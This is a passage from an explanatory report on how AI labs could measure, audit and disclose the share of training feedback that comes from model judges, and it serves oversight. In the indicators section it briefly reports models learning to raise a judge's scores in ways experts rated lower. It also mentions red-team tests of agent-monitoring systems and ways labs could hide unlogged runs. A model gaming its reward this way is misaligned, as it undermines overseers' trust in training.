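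The most important survey question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 49%. If all 16 employees had put it at 40%, the survey would have looked unanimous and reassuring.

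Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that people may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer when only those who gave a worrying one get a follow-up. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

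The wording could also have influenced respondents. The survey opened with a statement that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the questions in the key table were about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR rated the small sample as a minor issue, and the coarse answers and doubtful calibration as significant ones. These ratings make sense because even 1,600 answers to the same question would have left the chance anywhere between 0% and 50%. The doubt about calibration (how well people's estimates match reality) comes from METR's own research. According to Kwa, developers in METR's trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers overestimated AI, so poor calibration doesn't always make a model look safer than it is, but it does make the answers hard to use as evidence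 either way.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons outside the report. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Such evidence arrives too late to give early warning. METR recommended larger, neutrally worded surveys with an option for chances below 1%, and more leading indicators, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use compute and how much it spends on research inputs.

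A lab could apply these lessons when surveying the people who approve its rubrics. Asking "Do you feel in control of training?" would repeat most of the faults of Anthropic's survey. The lab would do better to ask each approver what percentage of the rubrics they approved last month they could explain without help. It could then choose ten of the approved rubrics at random, ask the approver to explain them, and compare the result with the estimate.

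### Indicators that work in pairs

Most of these measures are ambiguous on their own. The machine share can rise because a lab has weakened oversight or because it has found a better judge, and the overturn rate should help to distinguish the two. Waiting for two indicators to agree can also reduce false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a month, and their errors are unrelated, both will give one in the same month only 0.25% of the time. But the lab will also miss more real problems. If each indicator detects 80% of them, both will detect the same problem only 64% of the time, so a large movement in one indicator should still lead to a check.

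| Pair | Movement that should prompt action | Innocent explanation | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine share and overturn rate | Both rise | The judge now grades harder tasks | Re-grade mostly easy answers, or show reviewers the judge's verdict first |
| Rubric authorship and judge independence | Models write more rubrics while more rewards come from related judges | The lab's own model has become the most accurate judge | Name a person who changed one word as the author |
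| Judge's scores and people's scores for the same answers | The judge's scores rise while people's scores fall | A stricter group of reviewers has taken over | Compare scores only on prompts where the judge does well |
| Unreviewed judgements per reviewed one, and planted flaws caught | The ratio rises while reviewers catch fewer flaws | The lab has started planting subtler flaws | Plant obvious flaws, or tell reviewers when to expect them |

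Moderate changes in the first pair of indicators can combine into a large problem. Suppose the volume of model judgements doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 while the number of human judgements stays the same, and the overturn rate rises from 6% to 9%. The number of grades that a person would reject then triples, from 3,000 to 9,000. To find out whether harder tasks explain the higher overturn rate, the lab can have two people grade the same answers independently. If they disagree more often than before, the tasks have probably become harder; otherwise, the judge has probably become worse.

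For the second pair, it matters whether the same family of models both writes the rubrics and applies them. If related models wrote the rubrics behind 80% of rewards and issued 70% of the rewards, they did both for between 50% and 70% of rewards. A training log that records the rubric's author and the judge for each reward would give the exact figure. If a lab's own model has become the best judge, the lab could keep it in that role and have people or an unrelated model write more of the rubrics.

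The third pair can give the fastest warning. In Ye and Benton's experiments, models learned within a few hundred training steps to raise the judge's scores in ways that an expert rated lower, so a lab would need new human scores every hundred steps or so. To rule out a change of reviewers as the cause of a shift in human scores, the lab could ask the new reviewers to score some older answers. This pair could miss reward-seeking whenever the judge and people reward the same thing.

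The last pair guards against superficial review. Adding staff or allowing less time per case would improve the ratio, but reviewers who only glanced at the judgements would catch fewer planted flaws. To compare results between months, the lab should include some flaws of the same difficulty in every test and have someone outside the review team choose them.

How a lab counts can also distort these figures. Kwa describes similar problems in Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Some of the extra code may be wordier, some may be barely useful, and the average depends on who counts as an active contributor. A judge that splits one rubric into 20 criteria could produce 20 times as many judgements without affecting any more answers. If people kept grading whole answers, the machine share would rise with no change in oversight. A lab could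 also improve its review ratio by splitting only the judgements people already check into small criteria.

### Which thresholds anyone has proposed

Nobody appears to have proposed a threshold for the machine share, the overturn rate or any other measure of training feedback. Similarly, Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI publish metrics on the automation of AI research as a whole, but neither has said what value would lead it to limit development.

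Existing thresholds concern how capable or useful AI has become. Clymer and colleagues define one for the automation of most research and engineering. A lab crosses it when giving up its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By that point, they say, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models. But they describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". A lab also couldn't measure this one directly without trying both the layoffs and working without its agents.

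Anthropic has a more numerical threshold, which Chan and colleagues describe as squeezing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Even with a number, it can be hard to tell whether a lab has crossed the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

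METR then studied the question for 11 weeks with access to internal data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports an overall estimate of about two, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. If a threshold falls in the middle of such a wide range, a lab can defend saying either that it has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't.

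A threshold on overall speed can also trigger late. Kwa uses an estimate in which research speed depends on both researchers' output and compute:

research speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (compute growth)^0.45

With compute held constant, researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive for overall research to go twice as fast, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. Kwa thinks this would require AI to do more than 90% of coding. Others at METR disagree with the analysis, and the exponents are uncertain, but even with different values, people could lose track of much of the work long before the overall pace doubled.

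The comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues designed is the proposal closest to a real trigger, though no frontier lab has tried it yet. Independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the lab must pause any release that depends on that work until they can. Auditors of training feedback could ask why a rubric gives one criterion twice the weight of another. If a quarter of projects would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A modest programme would therefore catch widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss its beginning.

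Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. A fixed limit on the share of feedback that models generate would clearly have this problem, because a lab could stay below it by replacing a careful model judge with a crude automatic test.

A lab could avoid some of this by setting triggers for changes from its own baseline. If its overturn rate is 6% in a random sample of 2,000 grades, a later sample of the same size would show 8% or more by chance only about once in 250 comparisons. The lab could commit in advance to double the number of re-grades whenever that happens, and to stop using the judge for new rewards if the larger sample confirms the rise. It would also need to compare each result with the original baseline, because a rate that rose by half a point every month might never trigger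 an alarm if each result were compared only with the previous month's.

The size of the first response to an alarm also affects a lab's incentive to hide it. Chan and colleagues note that companies could understate their automation for fear of government intervention. A lab has much less reason to hide an alarm if the first one requires only a few days of extra grading than if every alarm stops a training run.

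## How labs could report figures that outsiders can trust

Even a lab with nothing alarming to hide has reasons to overstate or understate its machine share. Regulators might take a high share to mean that people have lost control of training, and a hospital choosing a model might prefer one that people had checked. Investors might see the same figure as a sign of low costs and fast progress. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment.

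A lab can give different audiences different figures without lying. The hypothetical run in earlier sections had four possible machine shares, so the lab could tell a regulator 45% and its investors 90%. Wording can also affect the impression a figure gives. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing Anthropic's research speed-up as "roughly two" would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

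Labs usually defend secrecy by citing competition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives details of compute and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted version of METR's study of the company's research speed, because the redacted information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

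A lab could publish the machine share without giving rivals much help. Knowing that models issued 70% of a competitor's rewards doesn't show anyone how to build a better judge. Rivals would learn more from the text of the rubrics, the judge's instructions, the number of human comparisons in each subject and the number of answers per prompt, all of which the lab could keep confidential. It could also withhold the judge's identity, which can be awkward to disclose because AI companies' terms often forbid customers to use a model's output to develop a competing one.

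### What disclosure laws require

None of the main disclosure laws in the EU, California or New York requires a developer to state what fraction of its training feedback came from models.

| Rule | What the developer discloses | Who sees it | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU template for summarizing training data | Whether it created synthetic data with AI, what types, and which models it used | The public | The amount of synthetic data, and any separate entry for feedback |
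| Documentation form in the EU's code of practice | How it annotated data and generated synthetic data, the main training steps, and what training optimizes for | The EU's AI Office and national regulators, on request; companies that build on the model see some parts | The fraction of labels or rewards that came from models |
| California's AB 2013 | Whether development used synthetic data generation, the types of labels in labelled datasets, and rough numbers of data points | The public | Who or what applied the labels |
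| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, serious incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | The public, except for incident reports and internal-use summaries, which go to the state | Synthetic data and feedback altogether |

The EU template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. A developer might reasonably treat a million AI-made preference labels as synthetic data and tick "yes", but it would also tick "yes" for one batch of model-written exercises. The answer therefore doesn't show how much the training relied on model-generated feedback.

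The documentation form comes closest to what an outsider needs. A developer has to describe the methods and resources it used to annotate data, and a full description would show whether people or models had compared the answers. But the description would be short and contain no figure, and the public would not normally see it. Signing the code is voluntary, although the AI Act itself requires similar documentation from most developers of general-purpose models.

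California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, defines synthetic data generation as the use of seed data to create artificial data that share some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. An AI judge's score for an answer doesn't clearly fit that definition, so a lab could train entirely on AI feedback and argue that it had no synthetic data generation to report. It could also list "preference labels" as a type of label without stating whether people or a model chose them.

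SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk, but its rule on trade secrets is useful. A company may redact them from the documents it publishes if it describes the nature of the redactions, justifies them and keeps the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also focuses on safety plans and incidents. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary pledges that Anthropic signed in 2026, commits companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators, who can check a figure for model feedback only if the company calculates one.

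In a January 2026 workshop report, Toner and colleagues concluded that early transparency mandates, including the EU's code and SB 53, do not focus on indicators of how far companies have automated AI research and development. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies volunteer, which is patchy partly because collecting the data costs money and brings companies little benefit. The report describes labs using model judges "at massive scale" to filter training data, grade solutions and train for safety, but its list of indicators, which Toner and colleagues call incomplete, does not include a count of model judgements. The closest indicator is spending on synthetic data.

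They also warn that strict mandates could backfire. Participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally, and a legal duty might give company lawyers more say over what officials hear. A mandate could also lock an outdated measure into law. This second risk is serious for the machine share because the figure depends heavily on how a lab counts distilled answers. A legislature could require the report and let a regulator revise the counting rules.

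### Four ways to report

A lab can publish its own figures, report them confidentially to a government, hire an outside auditor, or let evaluators work inside the company.

| Route | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public self-reporting | Contradictions between a lab's statements, and trends if the counting rule stays the same | A false figure, or a true one that the lab chose because it looked good |
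| Confidential reporting to government | Figures that look odd beside other labs' or conflict with public claims | False records, unless officials can inspect them |
| Outside audit | Errors in sampled records, and gaps between rules and practice | Deliberate concealment, except at the highest levels of access |
| Embedded evaluators | Habits that nobody writes down, and changes as they happen | Anything outside their access; the company may also redact what they find |

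Self-reporting is the easiest option and could start at once. Anthropic already publishes figures about its use of AI, and its *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. But readers often can't check that evidence. METR noted that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public material, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Voluntary answers also tend to leave out figures. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the university's transparency index, the summary of how Anthropic acquires data lists crawling, its own products, licensing, human annotation and synthetic generation, but gives no proportions.

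Chan and colleagues propose confidential reporting and industry totals for compute and spending, and both could cover the machine share too. Toner and colleagues describe a similar two-tier arrangement, in which officials receive sensitive details and the public gets a general account. In the United States, companies could report voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or the government could require reports under existing powers such as the Defense Production Act.

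A government reporting on the whole industry should publish both the average share of rewards that models issue at each lab, which describes the typical lab, and the models' share of all rewards, which depends more on the largest labs. Suppose models issue 60%, 70%, 80% and 98% of the rewards at four labs. The simple average is 77%. If the lab at 98% issues 70 million rewards and the others issue 10 million each, models account for about 90% of all the rewards.

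Totals can also reveal an individual lab's figures. If only two labs report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. With four labs, three would have to pool their figures to work out the fourth's. But if a fifth lab joins a year later and the others' figures have barely changed, the rise in the total is roughly what the new lab reported. The government could avoid this by publishing ranges instead of exact totals.

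An organisation outside government could collect the figures. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of catastrophic risk for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models internally. Competing labs will evidently trust one outside organisation with sensitive information, at least for a single study.

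### What an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The last column below applies these levels to the machine share.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Relevant evidence | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Staff interviews and written statements about training | The share fits what the lab told the auditor |
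| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, compute allocation records, some training data | The sampled records support the share |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All training data, detailed logs and compute accounting | No large undisclosed run would change the share |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The share holds even if the lab tried hard to deceive |

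Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates. In January 2026 they recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon.

Audits at levels 1 and 2 can find honest mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. Level 2 is still a sensible target for the machine share, because a lab has little reason to hide whole training runs until a regulator attaches consequences to the figure. The lab is far more likely to choose a flattering counting rule or mislabel some records, and an auditor who can read samples of the logs should catch both.

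The auditor also needs to be independent. Its pay should not depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues point out that this isn't enough because an auditor may still fear losing the next contract. They want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company, staff to wait before moving between auditors and labs, and researchers to urgently look for ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

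They also want audit findings to expire when the conditions they were based on change. For feedback, replacing a judge or moving a subject from human to model grading should count as such a change. Otherwise, an audited share of 70% would stay on a company's website long after the company had replaced the pipeline that was audited.

### Evaluators inside the lab

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The pledge, quoted in SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), covers "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Amodei compared the arrangement to the way bank regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. In October, Anthropic announced that the access had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to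 Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR had received company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

METR's study of Anthropic's research speed shows what an outside group can do with close access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

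Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

Outside evaluators working inside a lab can also test its controls, which they can't do by reading documents. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week tests in 2026, both of which uncovered new vulnerabilities. One METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and another worked with someone from Redwood Research to test OpenAI's. To test the controls on training feedback, an embedded evaluator could submit a flawed rubric and see whether anyone stopped it before it was used to produce rewards.

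SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that the company cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent, whereas a bank supervisor's powers come from law. The shortage of staff matters less for checking the machine share, because one person can check a useful sample of records in about a month.

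Labs also have to consider whether information they share with outsiders will stay secure. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its public-facing systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached anything sensitive. Evaluators could reduce the risk by examining reward records on the lab's own machines, an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues also suggest for audits.

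### A record for every reward

All four routes depend on what the lab wrote down at the time. A workable record needs only a few fields, shown here for one reward in a creative-writing run.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Run, step and subject | Run 12, step 840, short stories | Shares for each stage and subject |
| Source | Model judge | Direct share |
| Origin of the source's training labels | Not applicable; for a reward model, the mix of human and AI labels | Traced share |
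| Judge version | Code that identifies the exact weights and instructions | Spotting a change of judge during the run |
| Link to the trained model | Earlier version of the same model | Related share |
| Criterion and its author | Rubric 311, drafted by a model, edited and approved by a named person | Approval share |
| Human check | Re-graded before training; the person disagreed | Re-grade and overturn rates |
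| Conditions of the check | Reviewer had no AI help and did not see the verdict | Judging how much the check is worth |

Each record can point to where the lab stores the prompt and the answer instead of containing them. At 200 bytes each, the 20 million records of the hypothetical run would take up 4 gigabytes, little enough to fit on a phone. The lab can list rubrics separately, so that 100,000 rewards can refer to one entry that gives the rubric's author and approval. The lab should keep the same kind of record for verdicts it uses to filter text, but leave those verdicts out of the total.

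Some rewards have several sources. Suppose tests contribute 70% of the reward for a piece of code, and a model judge's style score contributes the other 30%. Recording the source only as "program" would omit the judge. The log should list both sources with their weights, so that the lab can count 30% of the reward as model-generated. This can still understate the judge's influence, because when every answer in a group passes the tests, the style score alone determines which answers GRPO reinforces.

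Because some annotators secretly use AI, the lab should also store its estimate of that contamination with each batch of human labels.

### What 1,000 records can show

A lab with a complete log can calculate its machine share exactly, so an auditor needs a sample only to test whether the entries are true. For each sampled record, the auditor can find the original answer, rerun the stated judge on it, open the rubric, and ask the named reviewer about the check. At ten minutes per record, 1,000 records would take 167 hours, or about a month of one person's work.

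The margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n records is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the auditor samples 1,000 records and finds a share of 90%, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true share in the log lies between 88% and 92%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 3,500 records.

The sample also limits how common an unseen category can be. If a fraction f of the records came from, say, an undeclared judge, the chance that 1,000 random records would include none of them is:

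chance of missing it = (1 − f)^1,000

A category that makes up 0.3% of the log has a 5% chance of being absent from the whole sample, so a category that is absent probably makes up less than 0.3%. But 0.3% of the log's 20 million rewards is 60,000, which could be every reward in a small subject such as medical advice. An auditor who cares about particular subjects should draw a separate sample from each.

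The calculation assumes that the auditor draws records from the whole log. It would be more convenient to pick ten runs and read 100 records from each, but records from one run tend to resemble one another. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between records in the same run, those 1,000 records are worth only about 92 independent ones:

1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 92

The margin then grows from 1.9 points to about 6. The auditor should also choose the records, but only after the lab can no longer edit the log.

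### Finding runs that are missing from the log

Auditors can't find an unlogged run by sampling the log. Suppose a lab logs 20 million rewards, 14 million of them from models, for a direct share of 70%, but doesn't log a run in which a judge model issued another 10 million. An auditor who read every record in the log would still calculate 70%, while the true share is 24 million out of 30 million, or 80%.

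The missing session still used chips, however, so the auditor can compare the log with the cluster's own records. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting. If the trained model, the reward model and the judge each have 100 billion parameters, the logged run should have needed about 4.7 × 10^22 operations, or about 53,000 chip-hours at a quarter of a high-end chip's peak speed. The unlogged session, with 500-token answers, would add about 5,700 chip-hours, so the cluster's records would show a total of about 59,000, more than the logged run should have needed.

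An auditor can easily miss a gap of 11%. If the chips had in fact run at 28% of their peak speed, the logged run and the secret session together would have taken about 53,000 chip-hours, the same total the auditor expected from the log alone. The auditor therefore needs the measured speed of each job rather than a typical figure.

The unlogged session would have cost about $11,000 at $2 per chip-hour, while Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion on compute in a quarter. Compute accounting can reveal a large hidden run but will miss many small ones. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that compute accounting is technically hard and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to trust a company's claims about compute. Their example of a level 3 finding covers only runs above "the agreed threshold". A report on feedback should also state the threshold.

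Employees may know about training runs that are missing from a lab's records, and telling an auditor about one could be more useful than supplying many more records. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for those who reveal that a company is withholding information.

### Cryptographic commitments and proofs

A lab can use cryptography to make later changes to its log detectable without publishing the log. Software passes each record through a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one remains. The lab publishes that final fingerprint, for example once a day. When an auditor later picks one of 20 million records, the lab can prove that the record was in the original log by supplying about 25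 other fingerprints, or 800 bytes.

The lab must add random characters to each record before hashing it, because reward records are so repetitive that an outsider could otherwise guess one, hash the guess and look for a match. The random numbers that select the audit sample must come from a source that neither side can predict, such as a public lottery held after the lab has published the fingerprint. Otherwise the lab could predict which records the auditor would read and alter them in advance.

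A commitment of this kind shows that nobody has changed the log since the lab published the fingerprint, but not that the log was complete or its entries true to begin with. If the lab had recorded a model's verdict as a person's, the fingerprint would still match.

Proofs of inference can show whether the stated judge really gave the verdict. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a particular response came from it. The method uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a computer did a calculation correctly, which can keep some of the inputs secret. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. A lab could also use them to prove which judge version produced a score without handing the judge to an auditor.

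*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that generating a proof adds 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model normally. The 4 million verdicts in the earlier compute example cost about $5,000, so proving all of them might cost $350,000 to $475,000. Proving a random sample of 1,000 might cost only around $100, if the overhead stays the same for small batches. But the proof covers only the judge's calculation, so a lab could prove that a verdict was genuine and then train on a different one.

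To close that gap, the lab would have to show that the logged data and rewards produced the final weights. It could do this by saving copies of the model throughout training. An auditor then picks a short segment between two copies, repeats the training with the logged rewards, and checks whether the result matches the second copy. If 10 of 1,000 segments contained unlogged rewards, an auditor who repeated 20 segments at random would have only an 18% chance of including one of the 10. A 95% chance would require repeating about 260 segments, or roughly a quarter of the run. The same training also gives slightly different results on different chips, so the auditor has to tolerate small mismatches, and a small manipulation could go unnoticed.

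Brundage and colleagues include cryptographic records of training only in levels 3 and 4, which they did not consider feasible yet. Such records cannot show whether a human annotator asked a chatbot before choosing an answer.

### A one-page reporting form

The form below has a public column for the figures readers need to interpret a share and a confidential column for details that could help a rival. The public column is filled in for the hypothetical run, with invented results for the human checks and the audit. A lab would publish the public column with each major model and send the confidential one to its auditor or regulator. Whenever it changes a counting rule, it should also recalculate the previous model's figures so that they stay comparable over time.

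| Item | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All reinforcement learning for the released model | Identifier and dates of every run |
| Counting rule | One reward per answer; mixed rewards divided by weight | Weights used in each mixed reward |
| Rewards | Models 14 million, programs 6 million, people none | Exact counts by subject; answers per prompt |
| Labels behind the reward model | AI 900,000, people 100,000 | Counts by subject; suppliers |
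| Direct share | 70% | Share for each subject and stage |
| Traced share | 65–67%, allowing for 5–30% AI use by annotators | Evidence for the contamination estimate |
| Related share | 50% | Name, version and origin of each judge |
| Filtering verdicts, outside the share | 2 million, all from models | Filters and their instructions |
| Criteria | People wrote all rubrics and tests | Text of the rubrics, tests and judge instructions |
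| Human checks | 2,000 random judge grades re-graded without AI help; 6% overturned | Results by subject; time per check; agreement between reviewers |
| Changes to rewards during the run | 40, of which people approved 31 beforehand | Log of each change and its approval |
| Independent evaluation | People compared the final model with its predecessor | Test prompts and full results |
| Compute check | Auditor matched the log to cluster records; smallest run it could detect | Chip-hours for each job; grading share of compute; unexplained use |
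| Outside audit | Auditor's name and payer; level 2; 1,000 records checked, 4 wrong | Sampled records and the auditor's notes |
| Redactions | Type of information withheld, the reason, and whether it affects the conclusions | Full version, kept for five years |
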